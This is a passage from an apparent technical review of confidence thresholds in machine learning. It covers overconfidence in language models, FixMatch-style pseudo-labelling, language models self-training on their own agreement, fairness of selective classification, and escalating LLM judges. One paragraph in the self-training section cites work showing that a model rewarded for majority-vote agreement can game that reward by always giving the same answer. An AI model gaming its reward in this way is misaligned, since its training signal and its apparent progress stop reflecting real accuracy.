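| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 points |

With accuracy this low, nearly all of the error must be overconfidence. It is largest for the models that score lowest on the exam, as the hard-easy effect would predict. But some of it may come from mistakes in the official answers. An investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and a model that confidently gives the right answer to one of those questions would look overconfident.

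Newer models get more of these questions right. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 55.5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Higher accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be. A model that gets 55.5% right can be overconfident by at most 44.5 points on average, even if it is certain of every answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident, however, on all four kinds of question in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, spatial reasoning, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know. The tests used different questions and prompts, but a model that is underconfident here and far too confident on *Humanity's Last Exam* fits the hard-easy effect.

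The last kind of question is an exception to that pattern. One example asks for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Nobody could work that out, but the best models weren't overconfident. Their confidence was about 25%, the chance of a blind guess among four options being right, and they were right more often than that. The models may have lowered their confidence enough because such questions are obviously hard.

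Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, did much worse. Nearly all its confidence values were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, so raising a threshold from 40% to 70% would hardly change which of its answers passed. It was also severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and exact words.

Language models can be well calibrated on some hard tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, while the stated confidence of some other models was usually 70 to 90 points off.

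*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models from six laboratories, provides the most direct evidence about thresholds. When the relevant evidence was buried, the models gave 167 wrong answers, 120 of them (72%) with a confidence above 80 out of 100. A filter set at 80 would have removed only the other 47. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 or more, so a threshold below 90 would have removed very few of them. Fable 5's confidence varied more.

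### Stated confidence, token probability and agreement

Nearly all the confidence values so far have been numbers that a model stated when asked. Researchers can also measure confidence by the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer (token probability), or by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation (2026)* warns that different confidence signals aren't interchangeable, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

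Whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated depends partly on when the researcher measures token probability. Michael and colleagues compared the two for GPT-4o and two Llama models, and found stated confidence slightly better calibrated in most cases. But their models had to reason before answering, and once a model has written "the answer should be C", the next C is almost certain, however doubtful the reasoning was. Xu and colleagues used the probability of the first token and found the reverse. On the expert questions, Llama-3-70B's average calibration error was 23 points for token probability and 43 for stated confidence.

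*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds similar disagreement among earlier studies and shows that changing the comparison method can change which signal is better, even when the answers stay the same.

Filters depend on ranking rather than calibration. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that token probability and a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning both ranked answers better than stated confidence did. This held on every dataset, averaged over five models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of the small model Gemma 3 4B, describes stated confidence as close to useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and reports better results from token probabilities and from the model's internal activations.

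*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared confidence signals for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA and 50 from AIME, a mathematics competition. On GPQA, agreement among repeated answers correlated most strongly with being right (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence). But stated confidence worked better as a filter. Its error rate averaged 0.30 across all retention rates, against 0.44 for agreement. With so few questions, either difference could be chance. On AIME, where the model got very little right, every signal was weak. The model gave a usable stated confidence on only 3 of the 50 questions, and those averaged 0.92.

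Agreement between a model's repeated answers is a less reliable sign of accuracy when something misleads the model in the same way each time. In the economics experiment, the five models with no reasoning mode got 14 points fewer right when a problem contained a red herring, but their answers agreed slightly more often across five attempts. Models that reason by default lost 11 points, and their answers agreed slightly less often. A filter based on agreement would therefore have detected only a faint sign of the errors in the reasoning models and none in the others.

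## Models that label their own training data above a threshold

In self-training, a model labels data, a filter keeps the confident labels, and the same model trains on them. A confident error therefore passes the filter, and training on it changes how the model labels similar items in the next round.

### FixMatch and its fixed threshold

FixMatch (Sohn et al., 2020) is still a common starting point for newer methods. It trains an image classifier on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. In each training step, it makes two altered copies of every unlabelled image. The weak copy is slightly shifted and perhaps mirrored, while the strong copy is heavily distorted.

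The model first classifies the weak copy. If its highest probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes the image's pseudo-label, and training pushes the model to assign the same class to the strong copy. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

loss on unlabelled images = (1 / *μB*) × Σ 1[max(*q*) ≥ *τ*] × H(*q̂*, *p*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *μB* | Number of unlabelled images in the step. *B* is the number of labelled images (64), and *μ* is 7, so *μB* is 448 |
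| Σ | Sum over those 448 images |
| *q* | The model's class probabilities for the weak copy |
| *τ* | The threshold, 0.95 |
| 1[…] | The mask: 1 if the condition in brackets holds, otherwise 0 |
| *q̂* | The pseudo-label, the most probable class in *q* |
| *p* | The model's class probabilities for the strong copy |
| H(*q̂*, *p*) | Cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that *p* gives to class *q̂* |

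An image with a top probability of 0.94 adds nothing to the loss, just like one with 0.20. An image that passes the threshold adds more when the model gives the pseudo-label a lower probability on the strong copy. If that probability is 0.60, for example, the image adds −ln(0.60), or 0.51, to the sum.

The full loss also includes the usual loss on the labelled images. Early in training, few unlabelled images pass the threshold, so the loss comes mostly from the labelled ones. Sohn and colleagues suggest that this creates a natural curriculum, in which the model trains on more unlabelled images as its confidence grows.

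With 250 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a collection of photos in ten classes, FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy. Older pseudo-labelling, which also uses a confidence threshold but not the two copies of each image, reached about 50%, so the threshold alone can't explain FixMatch's success. With four labels per class, FixMatch's accuracy was between 86% and 89% on CIFAR-10 but about 51% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

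### Hard classes and confident errors

To pass a threshold of 0.95, the top class must be at least 19 times as probable as all the others combined. This is difficult for classes that look alike. Suppose the unlabelled data contains 1,000 photos of cars and 1,000 of wolves. 900 of the car photos pass the threshold, 9 of them with the wrong label. 400 of the wolf photos pass, but 100 of those are mislabelled as huskies.

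The threshold keeps 90% of the cars and 40% of the wolves. Of those kept, 1% of the cars and 25% of the wolves are mislabeled. The model therefore trains on 891 correctly labeled cars but only 300 correctly labeled wolves. It also trains on 100 wolves labeled as huskies, which makes the two classes harder to separate.

The loss then reinforces these errors, a problem researchers call confirmation bias. If the weak copy of a wolf photo gets a probability of 0.97 for husky, training raises the probability of husky for the strong copy. That usually raises it for the weak copy too, so the photo is likely to pass the threshold again with the same wrong label. Only the labelled images, or correct labels on similar photos, can undo the error.

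Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, examined which images FixMatch rejects. Halfway through training on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels, they divided each image's distance from the centre of its true class by its distance from the nearest other class, both measured in the model's internal representation. A ratio near 1 means the image lies near the boundary between two classes. The median ratio was 0.43 for accepted images and 0.99 for rejected ones.

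So at least half of the rejected images were closer to their own class than to any other, though often only slightly. As in the worked example with 1,000 items, a filter that drops uncertain items loses many that the model had nearly right.

### Different thresholds, or none

FlexMatch (2021) gives each class its own threshold. It counts the unlabelled images that the model assigns to each class with a confidence above 0.95, and treats a low count as a sign that the model has not learned the class well. In its simplest form, the rule is:

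threshold for a class = 0.95 × (count for that class / highest count for any class)

If the model confidently labels 900 photos as cars and 300 as wolves, the threshold stays at 0.95 for cars but falls to about 0.32 for wolves. Many more wolf photos then pass, but so do more photos that the model mislabels as wolves.

The rule also uses the model's own confidence to estimate which classes are hard. If the model confidently mislabeled 600 huskies as wolves, the count for wolves would rise to 900, and FlexMatch would treat the class as well learned.

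Jiang and colleagues ran both methods under the same conditions, three times per setting. STL-10 contains photos in ten classes, and TissueMNIST contains biomedical images in eight.

| Images and number of labels | FixMatch error | FlexMatch error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 100 labels | 53.2% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 200 labels | 31.6% | 27.1% |
| STL-10, 40 labels | 18.8% | 14.1% |
| STL-10, 100 labels | 6.0% | 6.6% |
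| TissueMNIST, 100 labels | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| TissueMNIST, 200 labels | 53.2% | 54.5% |

FlexMatch made a large difference on CIFAR-100 but did slightly worse in three of the six settings. The model's overall accuracy doesn't explain this, because FixMatch had about the same error rate on CIFAR-100 with 100 labels as on TissueMNIST.

SoftMatch replaces the cut-off with a weight. It keeps a running average *m* of the model's confidence on unlabelled images, and a running standard deviation *s*. A label with confidence *c* gets full weight if *c* is at least *m*. Below that, its weight is:

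exp(−(*c* − *m*)² / 2*s*²)

When confidence has an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a label with confidence 0.70 gets a weight of 0.61, and one with confidence 0.60 gets a weight of 0.14, so hard images still contribute. But a wrong label with high confidence counts for more than a right label with low confidence, so weighting doesn't solve the ranking problem.

### Correcting the rejected labels

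Jiang and colleagues leave the filter unchanged and try to correct the labels of the images it rejects. They add a small second network that proposes a new label for each rejected image, as probabilities for all the classes, and scores how useful that correction is likely to be for training. The highest-scoring 20% to 50% of the rejected images then rejoin the training data with their new labels.

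To train the second network, the method trains a temporary copy of the classifier for one step on the corrected labels, then measures the copy's loss on the labelled images and the confident pseudo-labels. The second network learns to make corrections that reduce this loss and to give high scores to corrections that help.

Jiang and colleagues added this to five existing methods in each of the six settings above, and ran each combination three times. The error averaged over the three runs fell in all 30 combinations, by a mean of 1.49 points and by 4.97 at most, but the error rose in 17 of the 90 individual runs.

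Letting more uncertain labels through did not help FlexMatch unless the labels were corrected. In tests on CIFAR-100 with 100 labels, FlexMatch's error rose from 42.7% to 45.2% when Jiang and colleagues returned the selected images with their original labels, but fell to 38.5% when they used the corrected labels. In a separate test with 200 labels, lowering FlexMatch's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 slightly reduced overall accuracy.

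In the same test, Jiang and colleagues followed a fixed set of images near class boundaries. Plain FlexMatch classified 33.3% of these images correctly at its best point in training, and the version with corrections classified 46.1% correctly at its best point. These figures measure the trained classifier's predictions, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurate the corrected labels were.

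The effect of a correction varies between examples. One correction moved the true class from 19th place to first. Another moved it only from 74th to 23rd, but the classifier still learned the right answer, perhaps because the new label put much less weight on the original wrong class. A third moved it from second place to 40th, and the image still went back into the training data.

The method reduces only one of the two harms of filtering. It works on rejected images, so confident errors stay in the training data. The second network also learns partly from confident pseudo-labels, including the wrong ones.

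### When keeping every label works best

A filter is less useful when nearly all the labels are good. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *StreamHear*, trained a speech recogniser to transcribe company earnings calls as people speak. They first trained a teacher model on human transcripts of similar calls, then used its output as labels for the recogniser. The teacher can process each audio segment in full before transcribing it.

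They then kept the 25%, 50% or 75% of transcripts the teacher was most confident in, or all of them. The table shows the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words per 100 words of the correct transcript. "New" calls were not used in training, and "labelled" calls are those the teacher transcribed.

| Teacher transcripts kept | Earnings-21, new | Earnings-21, labelled | Earnings-22, new | Earnings-22, labelled |
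|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.19 | 9.62 | 12.46 | 10.81 |
| 25% | 6.92 | 8.65 | 11.99 | 10.17 |
| 50% | 6.83 | 8.28 | 11.86 | 9.87 |
| 75% | 6.72 | 8.01 | 11.80 | 9.68 |
| 100% | 6.63 | 7.77 | 11.76 | 9.56 |

Keeping all the transcripts gave the lowest error in every column. The teacher's error rate on the calls it labelled was 7.7% for Earnings-21 and 9.6% for Earnings-22. Even if all of its Earnings-21 errors had been in the least confident quarter of the transcripts, roughly 70% of the words in that quarter would still have been right. The student still learns from the correct words in a transcript with several wrong ones, whereas a wrong class label on an image gives it nothing correct to learn from.

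The teacher was a different, more accurate model that labelled the data only once, so the student's mistakes couldn't affect the labels. Part of the benefit may also come from longer training. Every run went through its data ten times, so runs with more transcripts had more training steps.

*Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio* (Chaparala, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for police radio. Speech recognisers labelled noisy recordings from Baltimore and Chicago, then trained on their own transcripts. The models had not first been trained on human transcripts of police radio. The figures below are for one of them, Qwen3-ASR. The last row shows a filter that could not be used in practice, because it needs human transcripts to keep only labels with a word error rate of 20 or less.

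| Labels kept | Baltimore: hours kept | Errors in kept labels | Errors on new audio | Chicago: hours kept | Errors in kept labels | Errors on new audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-training | – | – | 36.1 | – | – | 34.4 |
| All | 23.70 | 39.4 | 36.0 | 23.89 | 35.6 | 31.5 |
| Confident | 23.64 | 39.4 | 35.6 | 23.88 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Plausible to a language model | 16.09 | 33.4 | 35.0 | 18.17 | 28.8 | 30.5 |
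| Accurate | 5.56 | 9.9 | 32.8 | 9.22 | 11.4 | 27.0 |

When more than a third of the words are wrong, discarding most of the labels is worthwhile, provided the filter can identify the good ones. Chaparala and colleagues conclude that the models' confidence can't identify them, but their confidence threshold was so lenient that nearly everything passed. It was an average log-probability of −1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% per token (a word or part of one).

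With another model, Whisper, the same threshold removed only 1.35 of 23.89 hours from Chicago but reduced the errors in the remaining labels from 62 to 41 per 100 words, so confidence did identify some of the worst transcripts. A stricter threshold might have removed more of them, but Chaparala and colleagues didn't test one.

They also repeated the whole process three times with Qwen3-ASR, keeping the labels that the language model judged plausible. With each round, more labels passed the filter, and they contained more errors. For Baltimore, the audio kept rose from 16.1 to 18.9 hours, and errors in its labels rose from 33.4 to 36.6 per 100 words. Errors on new audio barely changed. Chaparala and colleagues suggest that the transcripts may have become more plausible without becoming more accurate. If so, self-training made errors harder for the filter to detect.

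### Filtering labels within an image

An image can need several labels at once, such as "buildings", "trees" and "pavement". Discarding the whole image over one doubtful label would waste the others, so Büyükbaş, Aptoula and colleagues filtered individual labels in *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026). They took models trained on one kind of image, such as photographs, and had them label another kind, such as clip art, for further training.

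They first excluded the least confident 30% of labels in each class, then gradually lowered that share to 10%. They measured confidence by how closely an image resembled a typical example of the class in the model's internal representation.

Filtering lowered mean average precision, averaged over five tasks, from 56.18 to 55.70. This score measures how well a model ranks images that belong to a class above those that don't, and a perfect score is 100. It fell by 1.85 on one task and by between 0.01 and 0.56 on three others, but rose by 0.45 on the move from photographs to clip art.

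Büyükbaş and colleagues caution that these were single runs and that their scores usually vary by 0.4 to 0.6 points between runs. They conclude only that this filter did not improve on keeping every label. The average loss comes mostly from one task, a transfer between two sets of aerial images, where their full method's scores varied by 1.63 points between runs. Without that task, the average loss would be 0.13 points.

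Their explanation is still useful. The typical examples come from the model's own predictions, so a label scores highly when it fits what the model already predicts. The filter then removes the cases where the model's two sources of evidence disagree, which are the cases from which it could learn something new.

### Language models that train on their own agreement

A language model can use agreement among its own answers as a measure of confidence. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to mathematics with EasyRL, which starts with 2,000 fairly easy problems with known answers and 18,000 harder ones without answers.

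The model first trains on the easy problems by reinforcement learning. It writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The model then answers each hard problem twice, and the method treats the results in one of three ways:

- If the two answers agree, it accepts that answer as the label.
- If they differ but uncertainty is moderate, the model sees its earlier answers and either picks one or solves the problem again. The result becomes the label.
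- If uncertainty is high, the problem waits for the next round.

The model then trains on the accepted labels together with the easy problems, and tries the remaining problems again.

Yu and colleagues define moderate uncertainty as an entropy of at most 0.3, where entropy measures how spread out the answers are. But two different answers always have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, so this limit would exclude every problem on which the answers differ. For the smallest model, the published counts instead match a rule that accepts 30% of those problems. Most of the labels accepted in the first round, about 4,500 of 7,483, therefore came from problems on which the model gave two different answers.

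Many of the accepted labels were wrong. The published accuracy may cover all the problems still unlabeled or only those whose labels were accepted, so the table gives the error rate among accepted labels under both readings. The estimate under the first reading is a minimum, because it assumes that every correct label was accepted.

| Round (smallest model) | Problems left | Labels accepted | Published accuracy | Wrong labels, if accuracy covers all problems left | Wrong labels, if it covers accepted labels |
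|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | 7,483 | 31.9% | at least 23% | 68% |
| 2 | 10,517 | 4,078 | 24.7% | at least 36% | 75% |
| 3 | 6,439 | 2,284 | 13.8% | at least 61% | 86% |

Deferring hard problems gives the model time to improve, but it also leaves the problems the model is worst at for the last rounds. By the third round, most of the labels that passed the threshold were wrong on either reading.

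The models' average score on five mathematics tests nevertheless rose over three rounds, from 32.6% to 40.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 38.5% to 50.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 21.4% to 24.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. When Yu and colleagues replaced the sorting of answers with ordinary training on unlabelled problems, the two Qwen models did worse.

One reason may be that many wrong labels have no effect in reinforcement learning. If none of the model's solutions matches the label, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem, apart from any penalty for badly formatted answers. A wrong label does the most harm when the model often gives that same wrong answer.

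Yu and colleagues also report that EasyRL beat training on the full dataset with true answers, by 40.3% to 39.5% for the smallest model and 50.6% to 49.5% for the 7B model. That lead depends on AIME24, a competition with only 30 problems. EasyRL solved three more of them than full training did for the smallest model, and two more for the 7B model. Averaged over the other four tests, training with true answers was slightly better for both models.

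### When the most common answer is wrong

Agreement identifies the answer a model gives most often, which may not be the right one. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 35% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 55% of the time, and spreads the other 10% over many different answers. Two attempts agree on the right answer about 12% of the time and on the common wrong one about 30% of the time. Of the labels that pass the filter, 71% are wrong, compared with 65% of single answers, so filtering makes the labels worse, as it did with the potato question.

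Training then rewards the common wrong answer. If that answer's share of attempts rises from 55% to 80%, two attempts will agree on it 64% of the time. Someone who tracks only agreement may mistake the model's greater consistency for progress.

The same process helps when the right answer is the most common one. If the two shares were reversed, 71% of the accepted labels would be right, and training would make the right answer more frequent. Whether self-training on agreement works therefore depends on how often the model's most common answer is correct, and it is probably correct less often on hard problems.

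Yu and colleagues cite Shafayat and colleagues' *Can large reasoning models self-train?* (2025) on the danger that models trained without true answers will learn to game the reward. When the reward is based on agreement with the majority vote, a model can get a perfect reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong.

EasyRL's results don't show clearly how quickly this happens. The smallest model's average was 40.3% after three rounds, 40.4% after four and 39.5% after five. Yu and colleagues suggest that errors in the labels may have accumulated. But the model's score on MATH, a much larger test than AIME24, kept rising, from 71.2% to 74.2%. The drop in the average came mainly from three fewer correct answers on AMC23, a 40-question test.

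The 2,000 problems with true answers stay in the training data throughout, so some of the reward never depends on labels the model produced. But those problems are rated 3 to 4.5 for difficulty on a ten-point scale, while the unlabelled ones start at 5. The true answers therefore offer little direct protection on the hard problems, where the model is most likely to repeat the same wrong answer.

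## Classifiers and model judges that answer only when confident

A hospital that uses a classifier to read chest X-rays can send a radiologist the images the classifier is unsure about. A company that uses one language model to grade another's answers can pass doubtful cases to a stronger model or a person. These systems follow a threshold that someone set in advance, unlike physicians who go by their own confidence when deciding whether to seek help.

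Referring rejected answers to a reviewer can remove one of the two harms of filtering, the loss of right answers. In the worked example with 1,000 items, the filter rejected 480 answers, 288 of them right. A reviewer who never makes mistakes would keep those 288 and correct the other 192. But the reviewer would never see the 52 wrong answers that passed the filter with a confidence of 0.9. Those errors affect 40 of the 400 hard items (10%) and 12 of the 600 easy ones (2%).

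Human reviewers make mistakes, and seeing a model's answer can cause some of them. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites an experiment in which people labelled less accurately when they first saw a wrong label from a language model. So it is safer for reviewers to decide before they see the model's answer.

Some studies of referral don't include a human reviewer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a model judge that searches the web when it is unsure, judges again, and flags the case for human review if it is still unsure. No human reviewed the flagged cases, so the results don't show how many a person would have judged correctly.

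### Accuracy in the worst group

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained classifiers on five datasets in which an irrelevant feature correlates with the label. In one, most waterbirds appear against water, so a classifier can learn to recognise the water instead of the bird. The researchers split each dataset into groups by label and feature, then raised the confidence threshold and measured accuracy in each group. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy before filtering.

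| Dataset | Task | Typical worst group | Its accuracy as the threshold rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photos of faces) | Blond or not | Blond men | Fell |
| Waterbirds (photos) | Waterbird or landbird | Waterbirds on land | Rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
| CheXpert-device (chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lungs or not | Patients with fluid but no support device | Rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
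| CivilComments (online comments) | Toxic or not | Toxic comments that mention Christianity | Rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | Whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or neither | "Neither" pairs with a word such as "never" | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, a threshold that kept half of all items raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. The error rate fell by less than a third in the worst group, compared with more than three-quarters in the next-worst.

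The X-ray result is the most worrying. The classifier's confidence was least useful for patients who had fluid around the lungs but no support device. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, which is one kind of support device, so the patients without a device may include some whom nobody has diagnosed yet.

### Why a higher threshold can lower accuracy

Jones and colleagues explain these results with a quantity called the margin. The margin of an answer is its confidence if the answer is right, and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. They measure confidence on a scale that starts at 0 for a coin toss. With two classes and a top probability of *p*, it is:

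*c* = ½ ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A probability of 0.88 gives a confidence of 1, and a probability of 0.98 gives a confidence of 2. Because this rescaling is increasing, it doesn't affect which answers a filter can keep.

A filter with threshold *τ* keeps right answers with a margin of at least *τ* and wrong answers with a margin of −*τ* or lower. Its accuracy is therefore:

P(margin ≥ *τ*) / [P(margin ≥ *τ*) + P(margin ≤ −*τ*)]

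The theorem applies to a group whose margins have a distribution that is symmetric about its mean and "left-log-concave". The second condition means that the logarithm of F(*x*), the share of items with a margin below *x*, is concave up to the mean. As *x* rises towards the mean in equal steps, each step increases F by a smaller percentage than the one before. A normal distribution meets both conditions.

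In such a group, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if at least half of the unfiltered answers are right, and never increases it if fewer than half are.

Suppose an easier and a harder group each contain 10,000 items. Margins in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 1 in the easier group and −0.5 in the harder one.

| Threshold (as a probability) | Easier group: right / wrong answers kept | Accuracy | Harder group: right / wrong answers kept | Accuracy |
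|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,413 / 1,587 | 84% | 3,085 / 6,915 | 31% |
| 0.88 | 5,000 / 228 | 96% | 668 / 3,085 | 18% |
| 0.98 | 1,587 / 13 | 99% | 62 / 668 | 8.5% |

The filter removes both right and wrong answers with margins close to zero. In the harder group, the distribution of margins peaks on the wrong-answer side of zero, so the right answers are in the tail and few of them are far from zero. A threshold of 0.88 removes 78% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones.

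This would not show up in overall accuracy. If 80% of items came from the easier group, overall accuracy would rise from 73% to 84% and then 90%, and anyone watching only that figure would keep raising the threshold.

As with the potato question, a classifier that chooses between two classes is at least 50% confident in its choice, so it must be overconfident about any group it gets mostly wrong. This was true of the blond men in CelebA, because the classifier got fewer than half of them right without a filter.

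The theorem doesn't cover every case in the table. In Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the classifier got more than half of the worst group right, but the margins weren't symmetric because they had a long tail of confident errors. Accuracy in these groups rose and then fell as the threshold became stricter. Jones and colleagues leave open which distributions produce this pattern.

### Gaps that widen while every group improves

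A filter can raise accuracy in every group and still favour the easy groups. Jones and colleagues measure this by comparing the filter with a hypothetical one that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group.

In the worked example, the real filter kept 468 of the judge's 756 right answers (62%) and 52 of its 244 wrong ones (21%). If it had kept the same percentages of right and wrong answers on hard items, 23% of the hard answers it kept would have been wrong, instead of the actual 33%.

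On all five datasets, the real filters did worse than the imaginary ones in the worst group. Jones and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid, at least when the classifier is right more than half the time in every group. To avoid it when the worst group has four times the error rate of the others, that group must also have at least four times the density of answers at the very bottom of the confidence scale. A classifier with a strong hard-easy effect is unlikely to meet that condition, because its confidence doesn't fall enough on hard items.

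To make the groups more equal before filtering, they trained new classifiers with group DRO, which reduces the loss in whichever group has the highest loss. Filtering then generally improved accuracy in the worst groups too, at close to the rate of the imaginary filter. Group DRO requires group labels for the training data.

Some apparent confident errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. In two MultiNLI groups, accuracy still dropped at very strict thresholds, so Jones and colleagues checked the 20 most confident examples by hand and found that 17 were mislabelled.

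Later work supports the main finding. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that letting models abstain lowered their overall error rate but did not balance their predictions between demographic groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that referring uncertain cases to people can also affect groups unequally. Models are often most uncertain about under-represented groups, so people in those groups would more often have to wait for a human decision.

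*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) shows that no confidence score is best everywhere. It compared two scores in models that match images with text, keeping 80% of the answers with each. One was a model's highest raw score for any class, and the other was the gap between its top scores. On the Waterbirds dataset, retention differed between groups 2.5 to 5.5 times as much with the gap as with the highest raw score. But the highest raw score increased the overall error rate there, and on another dataset, NICO++, it raised the error rate in the worst group by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Keeping the same share of every group therefore doesn't make the kept answers equally reliable.

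### Language models that judge other models' answers

Developers often ask a language model which of two answers to a question is better. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for accepting these judgments only when people are likely to agree with them. A judgment counts as right if it matches the preference of most human annotators, or of the single annotator if there is only one.

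Their method estimates confidence with "simulated annotators". The judge sees the same pair of answers five times, each time after a different set of five examples of human preferences. When the data allow it, each set comes from a different person. The judge's confidence is the average probability it gives to the preferred answer across the five prompts, so confidence is low when the prompts lead to different choices.

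On AlpacaEval, a set of questions for chat assistants, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from 22 points to 9.5. Most of the improvement seems to come from varying the examples rather than from imitating particular people. When Jung and colleagues replaced the preferences in the examples with random ones, the error still fell to 11.3 points.

The method sets the threshold using about 500 pairs that people have already judged. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts the disagreements with the human judgments among the pairs that pass, then calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, allowing for sampling error. It stops when this limit exceeds the rate the user will accept.

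Suppose the user accepts up to 10% disagreement, and 200 pairs pass a given threshold. If 12 of those pairs are disagreements (6%), the upper limit on the true disagreement rate at 90% confidence is about 8.8%, so the threshold is acceptable. With 15 disagreements (7.5%), the limit is about 10.5%, so the threshold is not acceptable, even though the observed rate is below 10%.

In at least 90% of random draws of the 500 pairs, this procedure is guaranteed to find a threshold that meets the target. The guarantee assumes that the 500 pairs come from the same source as the pairs the judge will evaluate later.

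Jung and colleagues also put three judges in a sequence. Mistral-7B judges each pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5-turbo, and if that model's confidence is also too low, to GPT-4-turbo. Pairs on which GPT-4-turbo's confidence is too low remain unjudged. The table compares this sequence with GPT-4-turbo alone, using a threshold equal to the target, over 1,000 random splits of the data.

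| Data and target agreement | Method | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR), 90% | GPT-4-turbo alone | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Summaries (TL;DR), 90% | Three judges | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chat answers (ChatArena), 85% | GPT-4-turbo alone | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Chat answers (ChatArena), 85% | Three judges | 63.2% | 91.0% |

On the chat answers, the three judges agreed with people on 85.8% of the pairs they judged. GPT-4-turbo judged every pair and agreed with people on 78.5%.

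The method left 37% of the chat pairs unjudged, and these pairs are also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected several human judgments per pair and found that, on average, 82% of people sided with the majority on the unjudged pairs, compared with 90% on the others. A single human reviewer might therefore not settle an unjudged pair.

The method was less successful when Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) retested it with newer judges in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*. They used four datasets, a target of 85%, and two sequences of judges, both ending with GPT-OSS-120B.

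| Dataset | Starting with Llama3-8B: pairs judged / runs that met the target | Starting with Mistral-7B: pairs judged / runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34% / 91% | 53% / 73% |
| Chatbot Arena | 52% / 90% | 85% / 74% |
| TL;DR | 46% / 74% | 59% / 59% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and safety) | 31% / 47% | 43% / 37% |

Jin and colleagues attribute the missed targets to cases where higher confidence doesn't mean more agreement with people, but that may not be the whole explanation. For a single judge, the procedure should remain valid even if confidence ranks the pairs badly, because it stops at the first threshold that fails. A poor ranking should make the judge keep fewer pairs, but not make it miss the target more often. Chance variation in the test pairs could explain some of the misses.

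A small network trained to estimate confidence, using about 3,000 extra examples per dataset, raised the success rate in every case, but only to 52% and 43% on HH-RLHF.

### What a guarantee on the average allows

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the error rate across all accepted items. The filter in the worked example would meet a 10% limit even though 33% of the hard answers it accepts are wrong, because most accepted answers are easy and few of those are wrong. If the judge had made no errors on the easy answers, the filter could have met the same limit with 43% of its accepted hard answers wrong.

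The overall error rate also depends on the mix of items. If half the incoming items were hard instead of 40%, the same filter would have an error rate of about 12%. A threshold that met the error limit during testing would then fail in use, even though the judge had not changed.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues tested this with three small language models that answered science exam questions (*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, 2026). They set thresholds for a 10% error rate on an equal mix of easy, medium and hard questions, then applied them to a mix in which half the questions were hard. The difficulty ratings in the table are based on another model's confidence.

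| Model | Runs over the limit, one threshold | Runs over the limit, separate thresholds by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39% | 7% |

Using another model to measure difficulty seems reasonable. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found that some pairs of model judges largely agreed on which documents were hard to assess, with correlations of up to 0.81, although it used only 30 documents. This agreement is a problem for escalation, because a second judge may also be unsure about the items that the first one escalates.

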